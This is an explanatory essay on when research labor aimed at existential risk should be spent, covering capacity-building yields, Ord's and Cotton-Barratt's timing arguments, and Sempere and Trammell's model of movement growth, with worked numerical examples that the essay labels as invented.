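# Why research labor on existential risk cannot be saved, and how it compounds instead

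## Why an hour of research cannot be banked

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The usual examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence. A fairly small number of people do research meant to make such outcomes less likely. That research needs money and research labor, meaning the hours of people able to do it. Research labor is measured in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is the work an established researcher does in a full-time year.

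A funder who suspects that research in ten years will be better aimed than research today, because people will know more about which dangers are serious, can save money to spend then. MacAskill's *When should an effective altruist donate* describes how a donor who wants to do as much good as possible can give now, save and give a larger sum later, or borrow to give more now and less in future. Labor seems impossible to save or borrow in this way. Michael Dickens, who builds models of donation timing, remarked in 2021 that nobody can save labor up except by turning it into capital and back. That is almost exactly right, but we need to define carefully what nobody can save.

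### Stocks and flows

Economists distinguish stocks, which are measured at a single moment, from flows, which are measured over an interval. An account balance of ten million dollars on the first of January is a stock. Hours of work are a flow, so a figure for them is meaningless without a period, such as "per week". Alfred Marshall drew the same contrast in *Principles of Economics* (1890), where he defined capital as "stored-up provision" for production and labor as the economic work people do with hand or head.

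Suppose a funder has $10 million in a field where a researcher costs $200,000 a year. (These figures are invented, like those in all the worked examples below.) Spent now, the money pays for 50 researcher-years, such as ten people for five years. If the funder instead waits five years and earns 5% a year above inflation, the money grows to about $12.8 million, which pays for 64 researcher-years if pay has not risen.

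If a team of ten researchers idles for the same five years, it will supply ten researcher-years per year when it starts work, the same as it could have supplied at the beginning. The 50 researcher-years from the idle period are lost. In practice the loss would be greater, because people leave a team that does nothing. If 15% of them leave each year, fewer than five of the ten remain after five years.

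Workers noticed this long before anyone modeled it. *Disposable time as a common-pool resource VI*, an essay on the bargaining position of labor, quotes the silk weaver William Longson, who said that a day's labor not sold that day was "lost to the labourer and to the whole community". It also cites Marx's observation that a worker's upkeep costs the same whether or not anyone hires him. Likewise, somebody has to pay the idle team's ten salaries for five years.

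It can still make sense to pay idle researchers. An essay in Mises Daily uses the term "pseudo-idleness" for resources that would earn nothing if their owner hired them out today, but that are worth more in their specialized form than as scrap. Keeping such resources available for later is a productive service. A laboratory that keeps ten virologists on the payroll through quiet years has them available when an outbreak starts, which may well justify the expense. The laboratory has preserved the team, which is a stock, but the team's hours are a flow, and those from the quiet years can't be used later.

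### Four apparent ways round

A researcher can try to save her labor by earning money now and hiring someone later, but she loses some of it both when she turns her hours into money and when she turns the money back into hours. Suppose she takes a software job for a year and saves $100,000 after tax and living costs. After five years at a 5% annual return, she has about $128,000, which buys 0.64 researcher-years at $200,000 each. If a fifth of that goes to searching, failed hires and training, 0.51 researcher-years are left.

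The rate is not always bad. Had she saved $400,000, the same sums would give about two researcher-years for one. But it is odd to call this storage. The software firm consumed her year. The hours she buys later belong to somebody else, who would have had them anyway and would have spent them on other work. So the trade gains research only if suitable people exist and the money really does draw them in. Where skilled people are the bottleneck and money is plentiful, the second conversion is the expensive one, because funders end up bidding for the same few candidates. (A patient funder might eventually hire AI systems instead, which would change that price.)

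A person can also postpone a career. Somebody who starts research at 30 instead of 25, and retires at 70 instead of 65, does the same number of years of research, five years later. This does shift labor in time, and it is probably the clearest case. But the late years come out of her retirement, and she has to stay healthy enough to work them. Postponing also fails completely if there is a deadline after which further human research no longer changes the outcome. Most people in the field have in mind the arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did). With a deadline in 2040, a career that starts in 2027 contributes thirteen years of research and one that starts in 2032 contributes eight. Working five more years after 2040 would not make up the difference, because research done then would come too late to matter.

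Unused capacity for overtime does not accumulate. People who normally work 40 hours a week work 60 in a crisis, but a researcher who declines 20 hours of overtime a week for five years, at 48 weeks a year, does not have 4,800 extra hours to use later. When the crisis comes, she can add 20 hours a week, the same as a colleague who joined last month. Neither can keep it up for long, since past some point tired people produce less in total than rested ones. It helps to arrive rested, but a few weeks of rest will usually do as well as five years.

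Finished research comes closest to being an exception. A proof or paper written this year can still benefit readers in ten years, so a lot of labor does reach the future this way. But the author has to choose the question now. Toby Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a policy research group in Oxford, gives the example of a person who considers AI the largest source of existential risk and so spends a decade working on it. If engineered pathogens look like the greater danger at the end of that decade, the results keep whatever value they have for AI safety, but the researcher cannot exchange them for an equal amount of virology. A funder who had saved money over the same decade could give it to virologists.

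Nobody can store an uncommitted hour of research, one that can still go to whichever question turns out to matter most when someone uses it. A researcher can stay available for later work, sell the hour and later buy someone else's, or permanently commit it to answering one question. Each option keeps something of value, but none turns this year's free hour into a free hour later.

### Putting hours into capacity

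A researcher who thinks later work will matter more can also spend hours now on making later research more plentiful or more productive. Capacity is the stock of people, skills, tools and trust that future research comes from. Labor spent on enlarging that stock is capacity-building, and labor spent on reducing the risk itself is direct work.

Research labor can compound through several channels. Recruitment means persuading someone who could do this research to do it. Training gives a willing recruit the skills, usually through courses and supervised projects. Mentoring also builds skill, but it is limited by the time of experienced researchers, who mentor one junior person at a time. Learning by doing requires no separate hours, because researchers become more productive as they work. Infrastructure means software, datasets and test suites that save later researchers from building their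 own.

Comparing an hour in one of these channels with an hour of direct work requires knowing the channel's return, lag, depreciation and counterfactual share. The return is the number of extra researcher-years gained before the deadline for each researcher-year put in. The lag is the time between putting the labor in and the first extra research that results. Depreciation is the yearly rate at which the new stock loses its usefulness as people leave, skills fade and software goes out of date. For the stock of people, it is called attrition, the yearly share who stop doing the research. The counterfactual share is the fraction of the result that would not have happened otherwise, which is easy to forget and hard to measure. If a fellowship trains twenty people and fourteen of them would have entered the field anyway, its counterfactual share is 0.3.

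These fit into one formula. An investment that costs c researcher-years yields, by a deadline T years away,

p · q · (1 − e^(−δ(T − L))) / δ

researcher-years, where p is the counterfactual share, q the recruit's yearly output relative to an established researcher, L the lag in years and δ the rate of attrition. Before T reaches L the yield is zero.

The recruit produces nothing for L years, then q a year for as long as she stays. The chance that she is still there s years after she starts producing is e^(−δs). Integrating q · e^(−δs) from s = 0 to s = T − L gives q · (1 − e^(−δ(T − L))) / δ, and multiplying by p removes the part that would have happened anyway.

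For a base case, suppose an established researcher spends half a year bringing one person into the field, so c = 0.5. Let p = 0.3, q = 0.5, L = 1 year and δ = 0.15, all invented values. Then p · q and δ are both 0.15 and cancel, which leaves a yield of 1 − e^(−0.15(T − 1)) researcher-years. The investment yields 0.26 researcher-years by year 3, about half of what went in, then breaks even at about 5.6 years and reaches 0.74 by year 10. The yield can never exceed 1.0, however distant the deadline, because the recruit eventually leaves. Dividing these yields by c gives returns of 0.52 at three years and 1.48 at ten, with a ceiling of 2.

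The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change from the base case | Yield by year 3 | Yield by year 10 | Break-even | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.74 | 5.6 years | 1.0 |
| Lag of 2 years instead of 1 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 6.6 years | 1.0 |
| Attrition of 0.075 instead of 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 4.8 years | 2.0 |
| Counterfactual share of 0.15 instead of 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.37 | never | 0.5 |

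When the deadline is near, the lag matters a great deal and attrition hardly at all, since few people have had time to leave; the reverse is true when the deadline is distant. If the ceiling, p · q / δ, does not exceed c, the investment never recovers the labor put into it, however long anyone waits. The last row is the most worrying because halving the counterfactual share is enough to cause this. If an organizer believes that 30% of her recruits came because of her, but the true share is 15%, her program will have a healthy-looking head count while losing research labor for as long as it operates.

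Nobody knows the deadline, and this uncertainty lowers the expected yield. If the deadline has the same chance of arriving each year, at a rate h, the expected yield is p · q · e^(−hL) / (δ + h). (Discounting later research at a constant yearly rate h gives the same expression.) With h = 0.1, the average wait is ten years and the expected yield is 0.54, compared with 0.74 for a deadline fixed at ten years. The yield is lower because the curve flattens, so an early deadline wipes out most of the gain while a late one adds little. On these numbers, the half-year of recruiting only just beats half a year of direct work.

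The formula counts only the first generation of recruits, but recruits can recruit others, which is why people speak of compounding. Suppose every recruit did so full time, on the same terms as the base case. Each would bring in q · p / c = 0.3 new people a year, against attrition of 0.15, and after allowing for the one-year lag the group would grow by about 12% a year. But nobody would be doing any research on existential risk. If the recruits gave half their time to recruiting, each would bring in 0.15 people a year, just enough to replace those who leave. The calculation assumes that the thousandth recruit is as easy to find as the first.

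### Money that is already buying capacity

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who was helping to run a research training program at the time, argued that the line between spending and saving is blurred even for money. He was challenging a common inference among longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the long-run future. Some of them, impressed by Philip Trammell's case that patient philanthropists should invest, concluded that they should keep their money in the markets rather than give it away.

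Cotton-Barratt allowed that a gift is spending for a single donor, but he saw most gifts as investments for the community as a whole. They pay for research, career development, books, websites and community-building, in the hope of later bringing in more people, money and sympathy for longtermist ideas. He thought the best of these had been very good investments, and that longtermism's resources had grown far faster than the stock market over the previous twenty years. He thought pure spending exists but is probably rare. His deliberately cartoonish example was a donation to the leading AI company simply to widen its lead, which would leave no additional people or goodwill behind. He guessed that only a small part of the movement's resources in 2070 would be money that had sat in financial investments since 2020.

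The comparison with the stock market is the weakest part of this argument. It is a judgment with no calculation behind it, about a movement that people discuss because it grew. A donor can also infer little about the next grant from a high average return in the past. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that his conclusion was not robust and that the answer depended on the opportunities available. He also did not want all the money spent within a year, since the later grants would be much worse than the early ones.

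A sharper objection is that the high returns from giving may not last. A poor household that receives a cash transfer may buy an iron roof and earn far more from it than any share index pays, but the gains spread through the roofer and the toolmaker into the general economy, where they grow at the ordinary rate. Giving earlier then only brings forward a few years of high returns, and the donor loses the market returns she could have collected first. If money spent on longtermist projects behaves the same way, calling it an investment is a mistake. The reply is that the gains from these projects need not spread out. When a grant produces more people who share the donor's aims, those people still direct what they have toward those aims, and can reinvest it once the easy growth is over.

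Cotton-Barratt accepted this and saw a consequence he had not had in mind when he wrote. A donor should discount the resources that come back unless the people directing them have judgment as good as her own future judgment, and he suspected that this condition might be hard to meet. The same condition applies to financial savings, since a donor's values can drift and governments can seize assets. For research labor the discount belongs in q, because a recruit who stays for twenty years but works on the wrong problems has a q only slightly above zero, even with no attrition.

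## Toby Ord's 2014 argument about which work to do first

Nobody can store a free hour of research, so people have to decide how to use each hour as it arrives. In his essay of 3 July 2014, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Toby Ord proposed that for the next ten years, people worried about existential risk should put more of their labor into choosing a direction, improving themselves and adding to their numbers. He thought research on particular risks should take a larger share in the decades after that. He based this on five considerations, one that favors waiting and four that favor starting early.

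### Nearsightedness and the four reasons to start early

Ord's reason to wait is nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what it will look like, how likely it is and what would help. Someone who starts early may work on the wrong risk, or on the wrong part of the right one. They may also solve a problem that mainstream researchers would have solved anyway, or struggle with a task that later tools make easy. Someone who does the work later makes fewer of these mistakes.

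Later developments have given the point some support. Ord's example was research on making self-improving AI safer. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he explained that people used to picture self-improvement as a single program rewriting its own source code until it was superintelligent. Today's version is a gradual loop in which thousands of researchers and AI systems build the next system together. Anyone who prepared only for the single program would have had to rethink a good deal.

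Course setting is working out what everyone else should work on. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it should be training generalists, each year before the switch produces more people with the wrong training. Only future effort can be redirected, so finding the mistake in the first year corrects far more of the work than finding it in the twentieth.

Self-improvement includes education, better time management, political influence and better-run organizations. Getting a degree is more useful at the start of a career because there are more years in which to use it. Ord counts only gains that last and need little upkeep. He thinks lowering the risk that an organization or a whole movement collapses is a particularly important form of self-improvement.

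Growth means using labor now to have more labor later. Money invested at a few percent above inflation buys about twice as much labor after two or three decades, and fundraising can do better than that for a while. Ord's main example is movement building, where the people who join bring in others. He thought a movement could grow by double-digit percentages each year until most of the easily interested people had joined. He also warned that rapid growth can dilute a movement, change its values or make it more likely to fall apart.

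The last consideration is serial depth. Some research has to happen in sequence, so the same number of researcher-years can achieve less if the work starts later. Suppose a proof needs six results, each of which depends on the one before and takes two people a year. Two people who start six years before the deadline finish in time. Twelve people who start one year before it supply the same twelve researcher-years, but they may have only the first result when time runs out.

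Ord was least certain about serial depth. The delays he knew of from the business literature were a couple of years at most, which is little reason to start decades ahead. Some people think the chains of sequential work are longer in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. The online forum question *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* starts from alignment researcher Nate Soares's claim that some theory needs one person to withdraw and think for several years in a row. Soares's examples are Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. If alignment is like that, a two-year head start is too short, but thirty years would be more than enough.

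### Growth that levels off

Growth and self-improvement both reward an early start, but in different ways. If a movement grows 20% a year until the deadline, starting a year sooner makes it about 20% larger by then. Self-improvement gives a single lasting boost. Ord pointed out that growth gives a similar boost if it soon reaches a plateau and stays there.

Ord gives the example of an organization that at first raises $10,000 a year after costs and, once it has improved, raises $1,000,000 a year. If it reaches the higher figure well before the deadline, starting to improve a year earlier gives it one more year at $1,000,000 and one fewer at $10,000. The gain is $990,000, however distant the deadline is. If the organization is still improving when the deadline arrives, the gain from starting a year earlier depends on how much it is raising per year by then, so a later deadline makes the gain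 larger.

Forecasts that assume exponential returns can be badly wrong. Growth of 20% a year multiplies a movement's size by about 6 in ten years and by about 237 in thirty. If growth stops at year ten, a forecaster who misses the plateau will overestimate the movement's size at year thirty by a factor of nearly forty.

### Guesses of ten and a hundred

Ord gave rough estimates. He found it "quite plausible" that specific research done now was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that labor used for growth or better direction could produce ten times as much value. He also thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred later hours.

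Ord gave no data or model for any of these guesses, and he ended by suggesting that quantitative models might reveal something he had missed. Researchers could at least test the first guess against history. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* describes a later project that planned to estimate nearsightedness from old predictions about how people would deal with coming challenges.

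For one hour to become a hundred in thirty years by steady compounding, it has to grow by 16.6% a year. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year, a range that includes this rate. At 10%, a hundredfold increase takes 48 years, and at 25% it takes about 21. But we can't tell from a community's growth rate how much of the growth deliberate recruiting caused, so one extra hour could yield far fewer than a hundred. It could also yield more, if a few organizers did most of the recruiting.

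### What changes with a shorter period

All of this depended on having a lot of time. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate was that roughly human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2040. Among those in the "Top 100" AI researchers, the median was 2050. He concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away.

That inference is too quick. An expert whose median date for AI is 2040 thinks it is as likely to come before then as after, so a good part of the risk may arrive much sooner than the median date. The case for growth also weakens fast as the period shrinks. At the same 16.6% a year, one hour becomes about 22 hours in twenty years, 4.6 in ten and 2.2 in five. These figures do not account for lag.

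Nearsightedness also matters less when the danger is five years off, because researchers can study systems that probably resemble the dangerous ones. The penalty for working now instead of later is then much smaller than tenfold. So a shorter period makes growth less valuable and direct work more valuable.

Whether self-improvement is still worthwhile depends on how quickly it makes up for the time it takes. A four-year degree leaves one year of use before a five-year deadline, while better time management can recover the time spent learning it within weeks. Course setting remains valuable even though there is less labor left to redirect, since a team with two years left still gains a great deal from learning in the first month that it has picked the wrong problem. Work that requires serial depth becomes more urgent, because a chain of research that needs five years must begin at once if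 the deadline is five years away.

### Cotton-Barratt's unknown deadline

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He accepted that Ord's considerations mostly favor building capacity first and doing direct work later, but argued that uncertainty about when a risk will arrive favors more direct work now. An unforeseen event can ruin long preparations. Also, only people working today can do anything about risks that arrive early, while many others will have the chance to work on later ones.

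The second point depends on diminishing returns. If nobody knows whether a problem needs ten researcher-years or ten thousand, a reasonable guess is that each doubling of the work adds about the same chance of solving it. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of x, the total work that everyone does before the solution is due, and one more researcher-year adds an amount proportional to 1/x. Suppose, for illustration, that a problem due soon will get 100 researcher-years and a problem due later will get 1,000. An extra researcher-year then adds ten times as much to the chance of solving the earlier problem.

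Cotton-Barratt applied this to safety work for AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, and "later", 20 to 70 years away. In his first model, the value of extra work on a problem is the probability of facing the problem, times the relevance of today's work to it, divided by the total work it will receive. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group where he worked, gave him estimates. The medians made AI soon 0.22 times as likely as AI later, with today's work 1.5 times as relevant and a tenth of the total effort. The ratio of soon to later is therefore

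0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

and extra work for the soon case is worth about three times as much.

This model assumes that work today has no effect on how much people do later. His second model assumes the opposite extreme, that work attracts more work in proportion, so raising the total done so far by 1% leaves it 1% higher permanently. With logarithmic returns, that permanent 1% increase is worth the same whenever the deadline falls. The median estimate was that the later case had received three times as much past work as the earlier one, so an extra researcher-year raises the total for the earlier case by three times the percentage. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work for the later case about 1.5 times as valuable as work for the earlier one.

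The results depend heavily on whose estimates are used. The five estimates of how many times more total effort the later problem would get ranged from 1.4 to 30. Using 1.4 instead of 10 lowers the first model's result to 0.46, which reverses the conclusion, while using 30 raises it to 9.9. Cotton-Barratt was hesitant to trust the output fully. He concluded that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude better than the other, and that people might be doing too little for the case where AI comes soon.

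Much of Cotton-Barratt's disagreement with Ord is only apparent. Ord asked whether research on a risk due in 2045 is better done in 2015 or in 2040, while Cotton-Barratt compared risks due at different times for someone working in 2015. Nearsightedness supports both of them, because someone in 2015 can see a danger due in 2025 more clearly than one due in 2045. They also agree that capacity-building is the better preparation for AI that comes late.

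Ord and Cotton-Barratt conflict over what a researcher should have done next in 2014, when she could not know whether the deadline would come early or late. Uncertainty about the deadline alone does not overturn Ord's guess. If research is worth ten times as much later but has an even chance of coming too late, waiting still has five times the expected value of doing it now. Cotton-Barratt's argument also depends on there being few workers in the early scenario, which makes each one's contribution more valuable.

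Online readers of the Global Priorities Project essay debated a weaker version of the scarcity point. One suggested that a researcher who starts soon does a larger fraction of all the work. Another replied that if she takes the easy problems, she leaves harder ones for everybody else, and the two effects cancel. This reply is fair, but it does not apply to Cotton-Barratt's first model, which counts past and future work alike. In that model, an extra researcher-year is worth more in the early scenario because that scenario gets less work in total, not because the researcher starts before others.

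### Direct research that brings people in

Ord allowed for some early direct work. A field may need specialist research to find out whether a risk is credible or which part of it deserves attention. It may also need published results before mainstream academics take it seriously, and if they do, the available labor could grow enormously. Ord also thought it would be extremely hard to keep a movement going if all its work stayed abstract for years. But he justified early direct research only by these effects on direction, self-improvement and growth.

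One online reader went further, arguing that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talking about it attracts people who like to talk. He also thought the results were valuable in themselves, since somebody has to do the work eventually.

If he is right, a year of direct work also adds future research labor, which would be missed by counting only deliberate capacity-building. In the earlier invented base case, with a ten-year deadline, one recruit who would not otherwise have come yields about 2.5 researcher-years. A year-long project that attracts an average of 0.2 such recruits therefore returns half a researcher-year, in addition to its findings. Half a year of deliberate recruiting returned 0.74 researcher-years, so recruiting still adds about three times as much labor per hour, but it produces no findings.

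### The portfolio in "Broad Timelines"

Ord returned to the question twelve years later in *Broad Timelines*, dated 19 March 2026. He put his median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He no longer planned around a single long period, and wanted a portfolio of work that hedges against AI arriving soon, when the world is least prepared, and includes projects that are useful only if it arrives late. He thought governments were hedging far too little. The people already working on AI risk were hedging strongly, but he worried that some of them had begun to bet on an early arrival.

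Ord's list of slow projects includes founding a research field, building a movement, completing a PhD and training students. He cited Giving What We Can, the donation pledge he launched with MacAskill in 2009, as evidence that such projects can be worthwhile. It had more than 10,000 members by 2026. He also cited AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to found as a field when he and Ord met ten years earlier, and which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord chose these examples because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence about the average attempt.

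Ord also considered the value of a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so he estimated that a book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline.

An estimate of 80% is too generous for a project that works by bringing in researchers. The 80% is the chance that the project produces any results before the deadline, but the deadline also cuts short the years in which recruits do research. A 1 in 5 chance over five years corresponds to a constant risk of about 4.5% a year. If recruits leave at 15% a year, the expected yield is about 62% of what it would be with no deadline. The project could still be worth choosing if it would otherwise be several times better than the alternatives. Ord told Wiblin a few months later that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, and could easily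 make that up if its impact would otherwise be ten or a hundred times as great.

Ord thought somebody should be preparing for each plausible date, but individuals didn't each have to hedge and could specialize according to what they were placed to do. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney similarly argues that people inside AI developers and key government offices should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about the forecast. Forethought divides the work by resource. It thinks that, for reducing the risk of an AI takeover, people who can already do direct work have the most influence if AI comes soon, while funders have more if it takes longer, since they need time to find good uses for large sums.

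In the forum discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one commenter agreed with broad forecasts but still thought most people should focus on AI arriving early. He gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. He also claimed that work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes later, whereas work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. If so, direct research on near-term systems loses little in the worlds where AI comes late, and the case for slow capacity-building depends on how much more it yields in those worlds. Ord's guess of a hundred times more would easily justify capacity-building, but with twelve years to go, the growth rate behind that guess gives a factor of about six.

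## Sempere and Trammell's model of a movement with people and money

Ord hoped that quantitative models would reveal something he had missed. Nuño Sempere built one during a 2020 summer fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute, with Philip Trammell as his mentor. It includes both the money and the people of a whole movement, with effective altruism as the main example. The movement can leave money invested and collect the return, but it can only assign people to tasks, and it shrinks unless it recruits replacements for those who leave.

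In a draft dated 22 September, *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere, 2020), membership grows exponentially while the share of members doing direct work falls toward zero. In the published version, *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021), the membership of a patient movement instead approaches a constant. The results differ because the two versions make different assumptions about recruitment.

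### Two laws of motion

In the 2020 draft, members either do direct work, recruit, or earn money and donate part of it, which effective altruists call earning to give. In simpler letters than Sempere's, the movement's money M and its membership N change as follows:

dM/dt = rM − D − R + w · (1 − x − y) · N

dN/dt = −δN + b · (R^λ · (yN)^(1−λ))^θ

In the first equation, the movement's money grows with investment returns and donations from members who earn, and shrinks with spending on direct work and recruitment. In the second, the number of members falls as people leave and rises with new recruits, whose number depends on the recruitment budget and on how many people do the recruiting.

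| Term | Meaning | Value in Sempere's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| M | Money the movement holds | $10 billion at the start |
| N | Number of members | 100,000 at the start |
| D, R | Yearly spending on direct work and on recruitment | The movement chooses |
| x, y | Shares of members in direct work and in recruitment; the rest earn | The movement chooses |
| r | Yearly return on invested money, above inflation | 6% |
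| w | Yearly donation from each member who earns | $2,000, rising 3% a year |
| δ | Attrition | 5% a year |
| b | Ease of recruiting | 0.5, rising 1% a year |
| λ | Weight of money, relative to people, in recruitment | 0.5 |
| θ | Returns to scale in recruitment | 0.44 |

With θ at 0.44, doubling both the recruiters and their budget increases the number of recruits by only 36%, whereas it would double the number if θ were 1. Neither equation has a term for saving a year of someone's work for later.

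Direct work also combines money and people, and each further unit of it is worth less than the one before. A higher value of the parameter η makes these returns diminish faster, and at η = 1 value rises with the logarithm of the work done. The best plan has the highest total value over all future time, discounted at 0.5% a year.

### Dividing people and money

Suppose 1,000 members do direct work with a budget of $6 million a year, and 100 members recruit with a budget of $200,000. (These figures are invented.) If money and people have equal weight, an extra direct worker adds as much as an extra $6,000 of budget. A member who stops earning costs the movement only $2,000 in donations, so the movement gains by moving earners into direct work. It should continue until the budget per direct worker falls to $2,000, which is already the budget per recruiter.

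Sempere derived the general rule. On the best path, money per person in direct work stays in fixed proportion to money per person in recruitment:

D / (xN) = constant · R / (yN)

The constant is 1 if money has the same weight in both activities, and higher if money matters more in direct work. The rule is necessary but not sufficient, because a movement with the right ratio could still have far too few people in both activities.

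In a later draft of *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, Sempere (2021) found that the budget per direct worker doesn't stay in proportion to the budget per recruiter if money can replace people in direct work more or less easily than the first draft assumed. As wages rise, the budget per direct worker should grow faster than the budget per recruiter if money replaces people easily, and more slowly if it replaces them poorly. Existential risk research is probably closer to the second case, since a larger budget is a poor substitute for an experienced researcher.

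### Growth that leaves direct work behind

In the September draft's first example, membership eventually grows by 2.96% a year:

(0.01 + 0.44 · 0.5 · 0.03) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.0296

One percentage point comes from recruiting getting 1% easier each year. The recruitment budget grows by 5.96% a year, and since a 1% larger budget brings in 0.22% more recruits, that adds 1.31 points. The remaining 0.65 points come from the growing number of recruiters.

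If recruiting stopped getting easier, growth would fall to 1.2% a year, and if wages stopped rising too, it would fall to zero. So in this model, recruits who recruit others do not produce lasting growth by themselves, but only amplify two outside trends that Sempere assumed. If recruiting became 1% harder each year, the membership would slowly shrink.

Sempere considered that recruiting might get harder over time, because economic growth gives potential members better alternatives. But in the 24 September version of *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, he wrote that recruiting seems to get easier in practice, as movements learn how to do it. He cited no data for this.

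In the first example, the share of members in direct work falls by about 0.82% a year, halving roughly every 84 years, while the share who recruit settles at a constant. The direct-work share falls because the best path raises spending on direct work by 5.14% a year and spending on recruitment by 5.96%, and the ratio rule shifts people toward recruitment along with the spending. Sempere called the result "quasi-Ponzi" because, as in a pyramid scheme, most participants eventually do something other than the activity the scheme claims to be about. The comparison is a little unfair, because a Ponzi scheme has no real product, whereas the number of direct workers in the model still grows by about 2.1% a year.

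The proof ruled out the opposite outcome, in which direct work outgrows everything else, because the share of members doing direct work can't exceed 100%. In a draft six months later, Sempere let the movement hire outsiders, which removes that limit. On the best path, the ratio of direct workers to recruiters then usually tends toward either zero or infinity. According to a note in the draft, Trammell strongly suspected that departures greatly outweigh spontaneous growth, in which case the movement should basically concentrate on direct work.

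### A simulation with 100,000 members

Sempere simulated the model with the values in the table and η = 0.9. He set the ease of recruiting to match a team of five that recruits five people a year on a budget of $20,000. At first, nearly all the members earn money, because their wages grow more slowly than investments do. He compared them to a movement of airline pilots whose pay is falling, and who should therefore earn while the pay is good and do direct work later.

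The share of members doing direct work reaches about 40% within the first thousand years and then slowly declines. Sempere reported that recruiters settle at around 0.5% of members, or 0.65% in the appendix. Even after 10,000 years, direct workers outnumber recruiters. With η at 0.9, the share in direct work eventually falls by only 0.02% a year and takes about 3,500 years to halve, so the quasi-Ponzi result makes no practical difference to anyone's plans.

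The figure of 0.5% also looks like a mistake, because the draft's own formulas give about 22%. A new member donates $2,000 a year, rising at 3%, and has a 5% yearly chance of leaving. With money earning 6%, she is worth

2,000 / (0.06 − 0.03 + 0.05) = $25,000

or 12.5 years of donations. To grow by 2.96% a year while losing 5%, the movement needs recruits equal to about 8% of its members each year, and together these are worth about one yearly donation per existing member. With θ at 0.44, it should put 44% of that value into recruitment, half as money and half as people's time, which takes 22% of the members. Sempere seems to have found the problem quickly. The version of 24 September gives about 10%, and by the end of the month he had raised the figure to about 20%.

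The same formulas give strange results for the first year. Recruiting is worthwhile until the next recruit costs $25,000, and the movement reaches that point with about 35 recruiters and a budget of $70,000. The recruiters bring in about 13 people that year, while 5,000 members leave. This is hard to reconcile with Sempere's report that membership stays roughly constant at first.

The best recruitment budget is the same whether the movement has a thousand members or a million. Sempere suggested this is because a movement should invest in recruitment until the return falls to what its money earns elsewhere, and the sum needed for that does not depend on how much it owns. A poor movement might have to borrow to do this, and if it couldn't, it would spend nearly everything on recruitment for a while.

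The advice to replace 5,000 people with 13 comes from using a single small team to set the ease of recruiting, then applying θ to the whole movement. In the model, a thousand recruiters with $4 million would bring in only about 65 people a year, ten times as many as the team of five for 200 times the effort. Two hundred teams in different cities would surely do better than that, though the figure might be right if they were all approaching the same few candidates.

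### Why the published movement stops growing

In the September draft, money can always make up for a shortage of recruiters. If the budget keeps rising, so does the number of recruits, and the movement can keep gaining more people than it loses. In the published version, the number of recruiters limits the number of recruits, however much money each recruiter has, and each additional recruiter brings in fewer people than the last. Losses stay proportional to membership, so they eventually catch up with recruitment.

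In the comments on the published version, one author explained this with a simplified example. Suppose a movement has unlimited money and all its members recruit, but N recruiters bring in only log N new people a year. If it loses 5% of its members each year, it stops growing when log N = 0.05N, at about 90 members. If the number of recruits depended instead on the square root of recruiters times money, the movement could keep growing as long as its budget did. The author called the diminishing returns in the first case "brutal", though he thought them plausible for a group that has become very large. He said that historical case studies could overturn the conclusion, and edited the published summary to make clear how much the conclusion depended on the assumption about diminishing returns.

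The published result applies if the movement is patient, meaning its discount rate is below r − γη, where γ is the growth rate of labor productivity. The shares of members in direct work and recruitment both approach constants, so the quasi-Ponzi result doesn't hold for people. It can still hold for money, because spending on the two activities grows at different rates. Sempere and Trammell found that nearly all spending eventually goes to whichever activity lets money substitute for people more effectively.

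Sempere and Trammell also concluded, tentatively, that a patient movement should eventually stop earning to give, since its money keeps growing while its labor does not. Trammell had argued in a podcast in March 2020 that the balance of money and people fluctuates, so donations would become scarce again. Because of the model, he and Sempere came to think this argument was wrong. They accepted that earning to give can still make sense for a movement with little money, or for members who earn exceptionally well.

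### Recruitment without limit, and the paradox of always investing

Suppose returns to recruiting are constant, so that each recruiter with $4,000 brings in one person a year, however many recruiters there are. This is the rate of Sempere's team of five. Two earning members can supply the $4,000, so one third of the members can recruit while the rest pay for it. Membership then grows by 33% a year before losses and 28% after them, much faster than money invested at 6%. A movement that started with 100,000 members would include everyone on Earth within 50 years. If returns rise instead, growth speeds up as the movement gets larger, and the equation gives an infinite membership in a finite time.

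Sempere described the best plan in such cases as a nearly instantaneous loop that "takes over the world". He set θ below 1 to prevent it. But with his other values, θ has to be below about 0.444, because above that the recruitment budget grows faster than the return on money, and the discounted value of the future membership becomes infinite. He chose 0.44, just below that limit, and gave no evidence for it.

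The model can also fail because waiting always looks better than acting. Suppose value rises in direct proportion to spending, money earns 6%, and the discount rate is 0.5%. Each year of waiting then makes the money worth about 5.5% more. Spending it in ten years does 1.7 times as much good as spending it now, and in a hundred years over 200 times as much. But a movement that always waits another year never spends anything and so achieves nothing.

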